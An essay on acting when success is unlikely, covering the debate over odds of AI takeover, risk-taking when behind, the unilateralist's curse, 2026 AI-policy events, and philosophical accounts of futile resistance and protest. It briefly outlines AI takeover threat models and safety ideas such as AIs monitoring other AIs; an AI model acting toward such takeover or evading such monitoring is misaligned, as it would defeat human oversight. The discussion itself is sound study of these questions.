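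The comparison is also weak because a defeated society usually has survivors, while in a card game like Magic it makes no difference how badly a player loses. Limiting the damage is pointless in Magic but may be the best thing a losing country can do. The comparison works better for human extinction, which leaves no survivors.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks Yudkowsky places humanity too low on the curve. In 2023 he argued that humanity had a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it gained no more influence and made no surprising discoveries. He called this outcome "success without dignity".

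He imagines two stages. In the first, companies build AI systems with roughly human abilities, and making them safe is fairly easy. The systems might learn ordinary human concepts from text, including what a supervisor actually wants, and need only a little more training to act on them. Companies could also train some AIs to report dangers in others, or try to provoke bad behaviour and then train it away. In the second stage, safe systems greatly outnumber dangerous ones. They help with research, produce convincing evidence of danger, or find and repair security holes, and this stops careless developers from causing a disaster.

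Karnofsky considers three common objections: AI may improve too quickly for the first stage to happen, human-level systems may almost always develop dangerous ambitions, and a few dangerous systems may be able to defeat many safe ones. He finds each plausible but less than 50% likely. That leaves room for quite long odds. If the objections were independent, each had a 49% chance of being right, and any of them would be fatal, humanity would escape all three only 13% of the time. (If they tend to be true or false together, the chance is higher.)

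His other argument is that successful human efforts usually look terrible up close. Campaigners eradicated smallpox, and no country has detonated a nuclear weapon outside tests since 1945, though both efforts involved many mistakes. He compares a flawed safety regime to a bed net with holes, because someone sleeping under one will not necessarily catch malaria. The comparison is fair for dangers that people can survive many times while they improve their defences. It is weaker if a single failure is fatal, and that is the point on which Yudkowsky disagrees with him.

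The disagreement affects what people should do. If only a miracle can help, the priorities are buying time and finding brilliant researchers. If humanity is on the steep part of the curve, many small things are worth doing, including security work, monitoring, talking to regulators and keeping a good reputation. Karnofsky suspects that some people favour the miracle view because they find research more pleasant than public relations. People can take his advice without settling the exact odds, because work that is useful on the steep part and at least harmless at the bottom is a good choice for anyone unsure where humanity is on the curve.

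### Gambling when behind

A side that expects to lose has a reason to take risks. Suppose it needs a score of +3 to win, and its results follow a bell curve with an average of 0. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread, is 1, the side wins about 0.1% of the time. If a riskier plan raises the standard deviation to 2, the side wins about 7% of the time. Even if the riskier plan also lowers the average to −1, the side wins 2.3% of the time, still far more often than with the safer plan. This is why an ice hockey team that is a goal down near the end replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker.

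The same thing happens on the logistic curve. A plan might be equally likely to add three bits to the log odds of survival or to remove three, so that the average change in log odds is zero. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, the plan changes it to either 0.8% or 0.01%, for an average of 0.4%. The plan quadruples the chance of survival because a chance that small can rise much further than it can fall.

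This reasoning works only if nothing worse than losing can happen. The riskier plan in the first example also raises the chance of a score of −3 or lower from 0.1% to 7%. The hockey team doesn't care, since losing by three goals is no worse than losing by one. For a resistance group, −3 might mean that the occupiers massacre a town in reprisal. If the massacre is as bad as victory is good, compared with an ordinary defeat, the two 7% chances cancel out. If it is twice as bad, the group should not carry out the plan.

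The gamble also helps only if the odds really are poor. If the chance of survival is 90%, the same three-bit gamble moves it to either 98.6% or 52.9%, an average of 75.8%. Someone who gambles out of mistaken pessimism therefore lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 14 percentage points on average, while someone who is right that the chance is 0.1% raises it by about 0.3 points.

Suppose someone is 95% confident that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 5% probability that it is 90%. Their overall estimate is about 4.6%, and the gamble lowers it to about 4.2%. If they instead knew that the chance was 4.6%, the gamble would raise it to about 14%. People whose pessimism comes from an uncertain argument should therefore be much more cautious than people who know the chance is low, even if both groups give the same overall estimate. All pessimism about AI, including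 Yudkowsky's, rests on arguments that could be wrong.

Finally, the people taking the risk must be the ones who bear it. A card player risks only their own game, but a plan to save humanity or a country risks other people's lives, and most of those people may believe their prospects are good. Ladish wants people to look for ways to win, but even he says long odds don't justify crazy or violent plans, most of which he expects to fail anyway. Yudkowsky adds that it makes little sense to break one's ethical rules for a plan that won't save the world.

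### The unilateralist's curse

Risky plans are more dangerous when many people can each act alone, because the person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the plan's value. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a plan would do more harm than good, and each person who considers it has a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If ten people judge independently and any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 people it is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%. This can happen even if no one in the group is reckless or malicious.

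If the same ten people agree to act only when at least six of them approve, the chance of a mistake falls to about three in a million. If all ten had to approve, they would act on a good plan only 60% of the time, assuming each person had a 95% chance of seeing that it was good. These figures also assume that people's errors are independent. In practice, friends read the same things and make the same mistakes, so a vote protects them less than the figures suggest.

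A reader replied to Ladish that it is much easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so an idea that inspires many people to do good work can still be harmful if it pushes a few towards something rash. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, though he thought that people drawn to destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out. That is some comfort when a plan needs skill, but less when one person is enough to leak something or start a panic.

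### The forecast that nobody would listen

In 2022, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to people who understood the danger of AI, because others would always say something more comforting. He added that even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Within a year his own organisation, MIRI, had changed its mind about the public. It had worked mainly on technical research, but in 2023 it made policy and communications its priority. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that the public and politicians had been more receptive than MIRI expected. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely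 to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. There was also bad news, as new AI systems had been more capable than some at MIRI expected.

The audience kept growing. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents a draft agreement that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

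In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted to be able to slow down later and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not ask for a stop or a pause. This is a much smaller request than MIRI's.

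Yudkowsky's prediction about competition has held up better than his prediction about attention. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that increasingly saw a need to slow down but felt that none could risk doing so alone. Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that in September US President Donald Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explained that Trump saw AI as a contest with China and wanted minimal regulation so that the United States would stay ahead. Congress was divided, and Garekar thought significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

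The government has sometimes acted. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model because of officials' findings. In late September, Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that included independent audits.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but says companies need to slow down enough to develop it safely. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that OpenAI had also recently made delays,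 and that its leaders argued the same day for limits on how far AI should surpass people. Amodei also asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

In 2022, this delay would have looked like a surprisingly good development, but it is harder to say how much difference it makes. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would make as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 92 weeks. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model's training, and it had released other new models the same month, as had OpenAI and Google.

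Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company had also already told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month. The post accepts that some delay probably happened, because false statements to investors carry legal risks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi makes the more basic objection that Anthropic, which hopes competitors will copy its safety practices, also encourages them to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. If the practices are inadequate, as Zvi thinks, the benefit of competitors copying them doesn't make up for the harm of competitors also copying the racing.

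The political situation was still changing in early December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly. The Democrats then won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. According to The Business Times, this had made safety legislation more likely, although Trump still preferred voluntary measures. One executive interviewed in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* expected little effect on leading AI systems before 2028, because companies were already building the data centres they needed.

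Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would listen "in the end", so his prediction could still come true. But he and his colleagues were surprised by how many people listened, and they changed their plans in response. They had spent years refining arguments that few people wanted to hear, so they had something ready to say when the audience appeared. He had recommended this kind of preparation for unexpected good news, but the good news came in politics, where he had not been looking for it.

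## Reasons to act that do not depend on winning

Under the expected value rule, an effort that makes no difference to the outcome is worth nothing, however high the stakes. Yet many people think some hopeless acts are right. Philosophers have examined this view most closely in the ethics of self-defence, where the hopeless act harms someone and so needs justification.

### The success condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives an example adapted from the philosopher Daniel Statman. Wayne is in a shelter surrounded by men who want to kill him, and nobody is coming to help. He could use his last bullets to shoot one or two of them, but the others would almost certainly still kill him. The question is whether he may shoot anyway.

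Two common rules imply that Wayne may not shoot. Under the success condition, defensive force is justified only if it has a reasonable prospect of success. Under the necessity condition, it must be the least harmful way of averting a threat. Wayne's shots would avert nothing, so they can't be necessary, and the deaths they caused would be gratuitous. He apparently has to put down his gun and wait. Statman treats this conclusion as a reason to reject any theory that leads to it, and most people share his reaction.

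The rules of self-defence work well in ordinary cases. If a victim can either kill an attacker, with a 90% chance of surviving, or break his arm, with a 10% chance, killing seems permissible. If breaking his arm would work 70% of the time, killing is harder to defend. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, accordingly treats necessity as a trade-off between the chance of success and the harm done. But if no option has any chance of success, the trade-off always favours doing no harm.

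People who admire a doomed defender like Wayne don't usually think that his shots are wrong and need to be excused by his terror. If shooting the attackers were justified because they deserve it, it would be just as justified the next day, when most people would call it revenge.

The just war tradition explicitly requires a reasonable prospect of success, but on the prevailing view, individuals may defend themselves even if they will probably fail. Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, defends this distinction and traces the requirement to assumptions about political authority. This makes sense because a government that goes to war risks the lives of people it is supposed to protect, while a person acting in self-defence risks only their own.

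Her distinction helps someone with one chance in a hundred, but not Wayne. *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (Husak, 2018) notes that Uniacke thinks people can't justify force as self-defence unless they believe it could at least partly fend off the threat. Either Wayne is defending something other than his life, or his justification isn't self-defence.

### Defending one's honour

Statman thinks Wayne is defending his honour. An attacker who treats people as objects threatens their standing as well as their bodies. By fighting back, victims show the attacker, themselves and anyone watching that they are not passive objects. Statman says such acts "necessarily succeed", so Wayne meets the success condition after all. This is a little too convenient, because if every determined act of resistance automatically meets the condition, it no longer rules much out.

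It is also unclear how much harm honour can justify. A serious insult threatens a person's honour, but doesn't entitle them to break anyone's arm. Statman answers that when the threat to honour comes with a physical attack that the victim can't stop, the seriousness of the attack sets the limit. He admits this is odd. Helen Frowe, who prefers to speak of moral standing, thinks the threat to standing grows with the physical threat but is less serious. She suggests that this lesser threat could justify a rape victim in breaking the rapist's wrist, even if doing so would not stop the rape.

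Frowe's limit is more natural, but it might not permit Wayne to kill anyone. In *Necessity and Liability*, Bowen imagines a victim who could retreat safely and call the police, but stays and kills the attacker. Bowen thinks defending her honour might justify breaking the attacker's leg, but not killing him.

Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, argues that Frowe's view has strange results in ordinary cases too. He imagines an attacker who, out of hatred, injures a helpless victim so badly that the victim will need a wheelchair for a long time. Suppose the assault on the victim's status is 40% as bad as the injury, and that the two harms together would justify killing the attacker but neither would alone. Then the victim may kill this attacker, if it were possible, but not someone who inflicted the same injury without contempt. Flanigan doubts that contempt makes so much difference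 to how much force people may use.

The honour view also has a problem with victims who don't fight. Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, points out that if a rape victim keeps her honour by resisting, she apparently loses it by not resisting, which is a terrible thing to say about her. If she keeps it either way, she doesn't need to harm her attacker to protect it, so the necessity condition again rules out the harm. It is hard to see how the honour view can escape this. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, similarly thinks that honour depends on a person's attitude to the attack, not on futile resistance.

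Øverland's own explanation is that culpable attackers have a weaker claim to protection. This explains why Wayne needs less reason to shoot his attackers than to shoot a passer-by. But he still needs some reason, as Flanigan points out, because harming people can be unjustified even if they have lost their right not to be harmed.

### Resistance as protest

Flanigan thinks the reason is protest. On his view, people who resist without hope are rejecting what the attacker is doing to them, and their act is justified when it is a fitting response. Gratitude is a fitting response to kindness in the same sense, and nobody has to show that saying thank you will produce good results.

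Flanigan says the protest must be proportionate to the wrong, directed at whoever is responsible, and adequate. The last condition explains why a victim may do more than say "no". Someone who wrecks a friend's car and mumbles "sorry" has expressed regret but hasn't apologised adequately. Flanigan thinks words can likewise be an inadequate response to a grave wrong, and that sometimes only a forceful act is enough.

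Flanigan's main example is Frederick Douglass, who as a slave fought back against Edward Covey, a man known for breaking the will of slaves. Douglass told Covey he would resist "come what might". Covey never beat him again, but could easily have had him punished or killed. Flanigan thinks Douglass was right to fight regardless of how it turned out.

Victims who don't resist fare much better under this view than under the honour view. A fitting response is more than permissible but less than obligatory, so people who stay still to avoid further injury have done nothing wrong and lost nothing.

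The protest view has more trouble explaining why the protest should hurt anyone. Bowen raised the same problem for honour, asking why someone who wants to express something shouldn't choose a harmless way to do it. Flanigan replies that non-violent protest often demands more from victims, who don't have to bear extra burdens to spare their attackers. Where non-violence would be no harder, he suggests that it is a gracious response, which the attacker doesn't merit, and so is not strictly the fitting one. This is not very convincing, because the civil rights marchers who walked from Selma to Montgomery rejected segregation at least as clearly as they would have by punching someone.

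Flanigan also treats fittingness as a basic idea with no deeper explanation, so people who disagree about whether a killing is adequate protest have little to argue from. His account is persuasive for Douglass's fists or a scratch on a rapist's face but less so for Wayne's bullets, although Øverland's point about culpable attackers may help to justify those.

### When other people pay

Wayne's bullets would hit only people who are trying to kill him, but resistance movements are rarely in that position. Suppose a group can shoot two soldiers, which will do nothing to end the occupation, and expects the occupiers to execute fifty villagers in return. In that case, the success condition looks much more reasonable. Øverland says that the condition matters more in war than in private self-defence because fighting a war normally kills innocent people, and normally only a likelihood of success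 can justify that. Oxford Political Review's *The Success Condition for Protests* (2020) describes a similar view of protest, in which a good enough chance of success makes the risks to others acceptable.

The group can't give the villagers a good answer by appealing to honour or protest. The villagers are not responsible for the occupation, so the group can't justify their deaths as part of a fitting response to it. The occupiers are mainly to blame for the executions, but the group knows they will follow if it acts.

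If the threat of reprisals always made resistance wrong, occupiers could make resistance wrong by being cruel enough. But this is a reason to resist only when resistance might make reprisals less useful to the occupiers, so it depends on results. If the shooting will change nothing, the group is asking fifty people to die so that it can express something.

The villagers might agree to the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal about consent, using the example of a rescuer who can save five people in a lift only by killing the man who is trying to murder them, which will also kill an innocent bystander. Suppose that saving five people would justify the bystander's death but saving four would not. Under the proposal, if even one of the five validly refuses rescue, the rescuer is not permitted to act, because the benefit to that person no longer counts. If the same principle applies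 to honour, fighters who say they are defending the honour of a whole village can count only the villagers who want them to defend it.

When a government decides whether to fight against long odds, it decides for millions of people who disagree. *Against the Odds* (Blog of the APA, 2024) gives the example of Ukraine, which had a just cause and a legal right to defend itself when Russia invaded in February 2022, but still had to consider its prospects. Many outside observers wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days, so governments should be slow to conclude that they have no reasonable prospect of success. What counts as success also matters, because a country that can't win may still be able to keep some of its territory or get better terms.

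### Speaking out for other people

People who are not victims can't appeal to their own honour in Statman's sense. In *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979), Thomas Hill considers why they might still denounce a serious injustice when they have no reasonable hope of preventing it. He thinks what makes such protest commendable is "not intended results but the underlying values expressed".

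One of those values is dissociation from evil. People belong to countries, professions and churches that do terrible things, often in their members' name. By denouncing the wrong, members refuse to side with the people doing it. Those more closely connected to the wrong have a stronger reason to do this, so a German judge in 1938 had more reason to denounce the Nazis than a farmer in Peru did.

The alternative is to keep quiet because speaking would do no good, or because silence would allow more useful work. Adams (1997) discusses the case of Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor who later joined the conspiracy against Hitler. In 1940, Bonhoeffer was in a café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up and gave the Hitler salute. Bonhoeffer did the same and told Bethge to raise his arm, because there were better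 things to risk their lives for. Adams accepts that Bonhoeffer's choice was defensible and maybe heroic, but thinks refusing would also have been admirable, even though a silent protest probably wouldn't have done much good.

Bonhoeffer's defence for staying silent depends on his having had something better to do than speak out. An official who stays silent for twenty years to preserve his influence, and never uses it, doesn't have that defence.

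Protesters' concern can shift from the people they are supposed to be helping to their own virtue, a shift Bernard Williams (1976) describes in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*. Someone protesting the treatment of prisoners might ask whether they would stop if the prisoners' families begged them to, because the guards were retaliating. If they would carry on to keep their own conscience clear, the protest has become self-indulgent.

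Protesters may sometimes think about themselves. Rolheiser, in *Protest, Sanity, and a Christian Response*, says that sometimes all a protest can do is save the protester's own sanity, and he thinks this is less private than it sounds. Saving one's sanity is a good reason to hold a candle outside a prison, but a poor reason to do something that makes life worse for the people inside.

### Quixotic action and living in truth

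The Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno found a model of hopeless action in Don Quixote, who attacks windmills because he thinks they are giants. Faas, in *Don Quixote, Hero of the Resistance*, summarises Unamuno's "quixotic pessimism" as a refusal to judge the value of a fight by its odds of success. Unamuno admired Quixote largely because he was willing to look ridiculous. On this view, fear of looking foolish stops people from doing worthwhile things at least as often as fear of failing does.

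There is some truth in that, but Quixote is an awkward hero. Early in the novel, he finds a farmer whipping a boy named Andrés and makes the farmer promise to stop. As soon as Quixote leaves, the farmer whips the boy harder. When they meet again, Andrés begs Quixote never to help him, even if he sees him being torn to pieces. Quixote was brave and right about the injustice, but Andrés suffered for it. Unamuno's refusal to calculate is easiest to admire in people who risk only themselves.

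In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), written under communist rule, the Czech playwright Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a sign in his window saying "Workers of the world, unite!" He doesn't care about the message. He puts the sign up because everyone does, and because it shows that he is obedient. One day he stops putting up the sign, stops voting in elections he knows are a farce, and begins to say what he thinks. Havel calls this living within the truth.

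The greengrocer will probably lose his job as manager and his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may lose their chance of higher education. But he no longer has to take part in a lie, and that gain is immediate. This is close to Hill's idea of dissociation, except that the greengrocer is also a victim of the system he helps keep going. Each shopkeeper who displays the sign makes it harder for others to refuse.

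Havel was also interested in effects. He thought the system depended on everyone pretending, so even one person who stopped was dangerous to it. In a 1969 letter to the reformist politician Alexander Dubček, he had argued that a purely moral act with no hope of immediate political effect could gradually gain political significance. Twenty years later, the regime fell and Havel became president. His case for living in truth is only partly independent of winning, because he thought the greengrocer would be right even if nothing changed but also expected that something might change.

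### If nobody is left to remember

People who resist without hope of winning often assume that someone will remember them. Statman quotes a leader of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising who said the fighters were struggling for "three lines in history". A society that loses a war can still have historians, but human extinction would leave nobody to record the resistance.

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2013) argues that the loss would go much deeper than this. By "afterlife" he means the lives of others after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone is infertile and humanity slowly dies out, though nobody dies early.

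Scheffler thinks that many people in these situations would stop seeing the point of much of what they do, such as cancer research that might take fifty years to produce a cure. He thinks that writing novels and studying history would also seem less worthwhile, because they belong to traditions that people expect to continue. Most people stay committed to such things even though they know they will die. In this respect, the survival of strangers seems to matter more to them than their own.

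If he is right, certain extinction would also undermine many expressive reasons. But people facing long odds don't know that humanity will die out. If, as he argues, much of what they value now depends on humanity continuing, then even those who care little about future generations have more to lose from extinction, and so more reason to try to prevent it.

The replies to Scheffler suggest that much would still matter even if extinction were certain. Harry Frankfurt argues that things like music and friendship are valuable in themselves, so people could still enjoy them. Susan Wolf thinks that people would still have reason to care for and comfort one another. She also points out that humanity will die out eventually and hardly anyone thinks this makes life pointless today, so it is unclear why a closer date should. Scheffler's claim is most plausible as a prediction about many people's feelings.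 But people who felt that nothing mattered could be wrong, since a nurse, for example, would still have good reason to relieve a patient's pain.

Protest in Flanigan's sense must be addressed to someone. Nobody can protest against an asteroid, and he says that shouting into the void is not fitting protest. But if a government were about to start a nuclear war that would kill everyone, people could still tell it that it was doing wrong, and their protest would be just as fitting even if nobody survived to hear about it. Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" is a different kind of reason, despite the name, because he measures dignity by how much people improve humanity's odds.

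In *Tragic Sense of Life* (1913), Unamuno takes up the French writer Senancour's line that if nothingness awaits us, we should act so that it would be an unjust fate. People can do this without an audience, even if they are sure they will fail, but the idea won't move anyone who doesn't already care what they deserve.

### Hidden consequences

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can say that all these reasons are really about long-run effects, because resistance deters future attackers and protest encourages other people. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) defends protests that largely failed, including the 1989 protest by the man who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square, and argues that whether a protest is worthwhile often doesn't depend on what it will achieve. But it also grants that these protests inspired people around the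 world.

People who defend hopeless struggle often appeal to its possible results. One reader of *Fighting without hope*, a forum post about people who work against the dangers of AI, praised tragic heroes who fight on when it seems completely irrational. But his reason was that fighting on might improve the odds by allowing time for more information or help to arrive.

The usual way to test whether resistance can be justified apart from its good effects is to imagine a case where it has none. Husak discusses a victim whose resistance will not deter anyone, now or later. Most people still think that she may scratch her attacker. A consequentialist can reply that these intuitions come from real life, where resistance often does some good, and that people can't switch them off when considering a hypothetical case. This may well be true, but it explains where the intuition came from without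 showing that it is mistaken.

Justifying the act by its power to inspire also seems to get the reasons wrong. If standing in front of the tanks was right because it inspired others, the man's act would have been much less justified if no photographers had been there. It would certainly have been less useful, but few people would think that he had made a mistake.

A consequentialist can count protest itself as good, apart from its effects. That means giving up the claim that expressive reasons are really reasons to bring about some further effect, and it creates a new problem. If protest is a good to be maximised, people should suppress one sincere protest whenever doing so would lead to two others. Flanigan avoids this problem by arguing that the reason to protest comes from the wrong itself, not from any value the protest produces, just as the reason to thank someone comes from their kindness.

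The disagreement matters most when a protest would backfire. Suppose denouncing a regime would only lead the police to arrest ten more people. A consequentialist sees no reason to speak, while someone who agrees with Hill sees one but should usually still keep quiet, because ten people's freedom matters more than making one's position clear. If only the speaker is at risk, the consequentialist still has to call the protest a waste, but Hill can call it admirable.

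## The case for stopping or choosing another goal

People who carry on with a hopeless protest are using time that could help someone else. A person who spends their last ten working years on a lost cause can't spend them on one that would have succeeded. The people the other cause would have helped rarely complain, because they usually don't know that anyone considered helping them.

### What else the effort could do

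The opportunity cost of pursuing a goal is the value of the best alternative. Suppose a campaigner's work over the next few years would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of reaching a goal worth 100 units, for an expected gain of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units. The same work would add 5 percentage points to the chance of reaching a more modest goal worth 4 units, for an expected gain of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units. The campaigner should switch to the modest goal, because the same work is expected to do twice as much good there.

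This answer is sensitive to errors in the campaigner's estimate. If their real effect on the first goal is three times what they think, staying is worth 0.3 units and they should not switch. An error that large would be normal for this kind of estimate.

Being unsure also makes staying look somewhat better. Suppose the campaigner thinks the estimate of 0.1 points is equally likely to be three times too low or three times too high. The true figure is then either 0.3 or 0.033, which makes staying worth 0.167 units on average. Switching is still better, but by much less. If the campaigner could learn the true figure first, they would stay if it was 0.3 and switch, for a gain of 0.2, if it was 0.033. The average gain would be 0.25. Finding out is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than a fifth of their remaining time, assuming the gains shrink in proportion to the time left.

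Past effort should not affect the choice. Someone who has given a cause fifteen years won't get them back by giving it a sixteenth. The skills and contacts they gained do count, because these increase the difference that another year would make. One test is to ask whether a newcomer with the same skills and contacts should join today. Leaders of losing wars often fail this test when they say that stopping would mean the dead had died for nothing. More deaths can't change what the earlier ones achieved. (Loyalty to dead comrades may be an expressive reason to continue, but then it has to justify the new deaths by itself.)

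### A cause that claims everything

Opportunity cost can also be an argument against stopping. If the stakes are astronomically large, every evening with friends seems to mean that more people will die. The usual complaint, which philosophers call the demandingness objection, is that a moral theory can't be correct if it requires too much of people.

*The Tyranny of Existential Risk* says that a single heroic act can feel noble, but a demand to give one's whole life to a cause feels much less so. It considers the reply that the demand still leaves room for rest and friendship, because people need both to work well. This reply is weaker when the catastrophe is close, since rest may not have time to improve anyone's work, and it is also a bleak reason to have friends.

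People may not know whether they are helping. The post suggests that promoting AI safety may have sped up AI development. If the campaigner has a 60% chance of adding 0.1 points to the chance of success and a 40% chance of taking 0.1 points away, the average gain is only 0.02 points, a fifth of the original estimate. The post argues that people in this position should still work to find out whether their efforts help or do harm, so the demand applies to them too.

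A better response is that people may guide their lives by things other than doing the most good. Bostrom offered his rule only to people acting out of impersonal concern. A father who reads to his daughter instead of working late on asteroid defence hasn't made an error in reasoning. This matters more when the odds are long, because someone who gives up everything else for a cause that fails may have very little left.

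### Preparing to fail

People who stop trying to prevent a disaster can still pursue other goals. They can soften its effects by storing food, building shelters or negotiating milder terms of surrender. They can prepare for recovery by preserving seeds, tools and technical knowledge. They can also try to keep their values alive, as exiles do when they run schools in a banned language, because survivors who rebuild their industry may not rebuild decent institutions. The philosopher Jonathan Lear uses the term "radical hope" for the hope that some good life will be possible after a way of life collapses. People can also try to live well in the time left.

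These options depend on the threat. Seeds and books are useful only if somebody survives to use them. If the threat is human extinction, the remaining options are to live well, delay the end, or make it less painful.

Preparing for failure is worth more when failure is more likely. If p is the chance of success and preparation improves the outcome of failure by e, then preparation has an expected value of (1 − p) × e. If e is 0.5 units, preparation is worth 0.495 units when the chance of success is 1%, but only 0.05 when it is 90%. The campaigner's work on the main goal is worth 0.1 in either case, so they should prepare for failure if the odds are long and keep working on the main goal if the odds are good. Pessimism is therefore a reason to change goals even if it doesn't make people's current work less useful.

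Preparation can also make failure more likely. A government that openly plans its exile may convince its soldiers that the war is lost. If the plans lower the chance of victory from 1% to 0.5%, that loss cancels the gain from preparing.

### Futures between the extremes

No other goal is as important as preventing the worst outcomes if every possible future is either wonderful or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and argues against it.

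Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. The paper replies with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is valuable and not care, or avoid learning it so that he wouldn't change his mind.

Another defence of Dichotomy is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, so that any decent future comes close to it. A hundred billion happy people on an unspoiled Earth might already be near the limit. The paper replies that there seems to be no similar limit to how bad things can get, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If so, pessimists could do a lot of good by making a terrible future somewhat less terrible.

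The paper takes no position on a further defence, that the best use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other. Even if this is true, groups with different values could divide the resources of space, and the future would then be good in proportion to the share controlled by groups with better values.

The paper's main example is whether to form a strong world government. This government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. If surviving without it is worth 100, refusing has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, while accepting has an expected value of 95. Someone following Bostrom's rule would accept, which is the worse choice.

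The better choice depends on the risk. The two options are equal at a risk of 5%, but at 20% refusing would give only 80, so the world government would be better. This example therefore helps pessimists less than the point about terrible futures does.

Extinction is permanent, but according to the paper, some smaller improvements to the future could also last instead of fading over millions of years. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and a group that settled a star system might be able to hold it against much stronger attackers. The paper recommends working on any issue where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as the legal rights of digital minds or the rules for settling space. These goals are almost as ambitious as preventing extinction, so the argument doesn't support leaving a global cause for a local one.

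### The climate pessimists

Several writers on climate change recommend more local or personal goals. Higgins (2022), in *Climate Pessimism and Human Nature*, discusses people who believe it is too late to prevent catastrophic heating. Some, such as Rupert Read and Jem Bendell, are still activists. Jonathan Franzen, Roy Scranton and Paul Kingsnorth are more interested in how individuals should live with what is coming.

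In 2015, the novelist Jonathan Franzen compared the Earth to a patient with bad cancer. People could treat it aggressively, covering the landscape with dams, solar farms and wind turbines, or choose a gentler treatment that allowed a better quality of life. In his 2019 essay "What If We Stopped Pretending", he argued that the world would almost certainly fail to keep warming below two degrees. He still saw a strong case for cutting emissions, but he wanted more resources to go to conservation and adapting to a hotter climate, and fewer to giant renewable energy projects. He also counted any movement towards a more just and civil society as climate action, and advised readers to fight smaller, local battles they had a realistic hope of winning. His example was a gardening project for homeless people in Santa Cruz, California.

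This is close to the campaigner's decision to switch, though Franzen doesn't estimate how much good either kind of work does.

Kingsnorth, who founded the Dark Mountain Project with Dougald Hine, had made a similar argument in 2012. He thought environmentalists had become so obsessed with climate change that they were failing to protect wild places and even helping to destroy them. He and Hine wanted people to stop pretending that technology and "sustainability" could save industrial civilisation.

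Scranton, who served in Iraq as a US Army private, mostly recommends a change of mind. In *Learning to Die in the Anthropocene* (2015), he asks readers to accept that their civilisation "is already dead" and to let go of the ego, certainty and even hope. He thinks humanity can survive and adapt if people accept their limits and look after their shared cultural heritage. He has little faith in marches, because the marchers consume energy but don't control its production. Higgins finds this simplistic, given the influence of movements such as Fridays for Future. But he also defends Scranton against critics who call him a mere prophet of doom. The climate scientist Michael Mann, for example, cited a Scranton book as *We're Doomed*, when its full title is *We're Doomed. Now What?*

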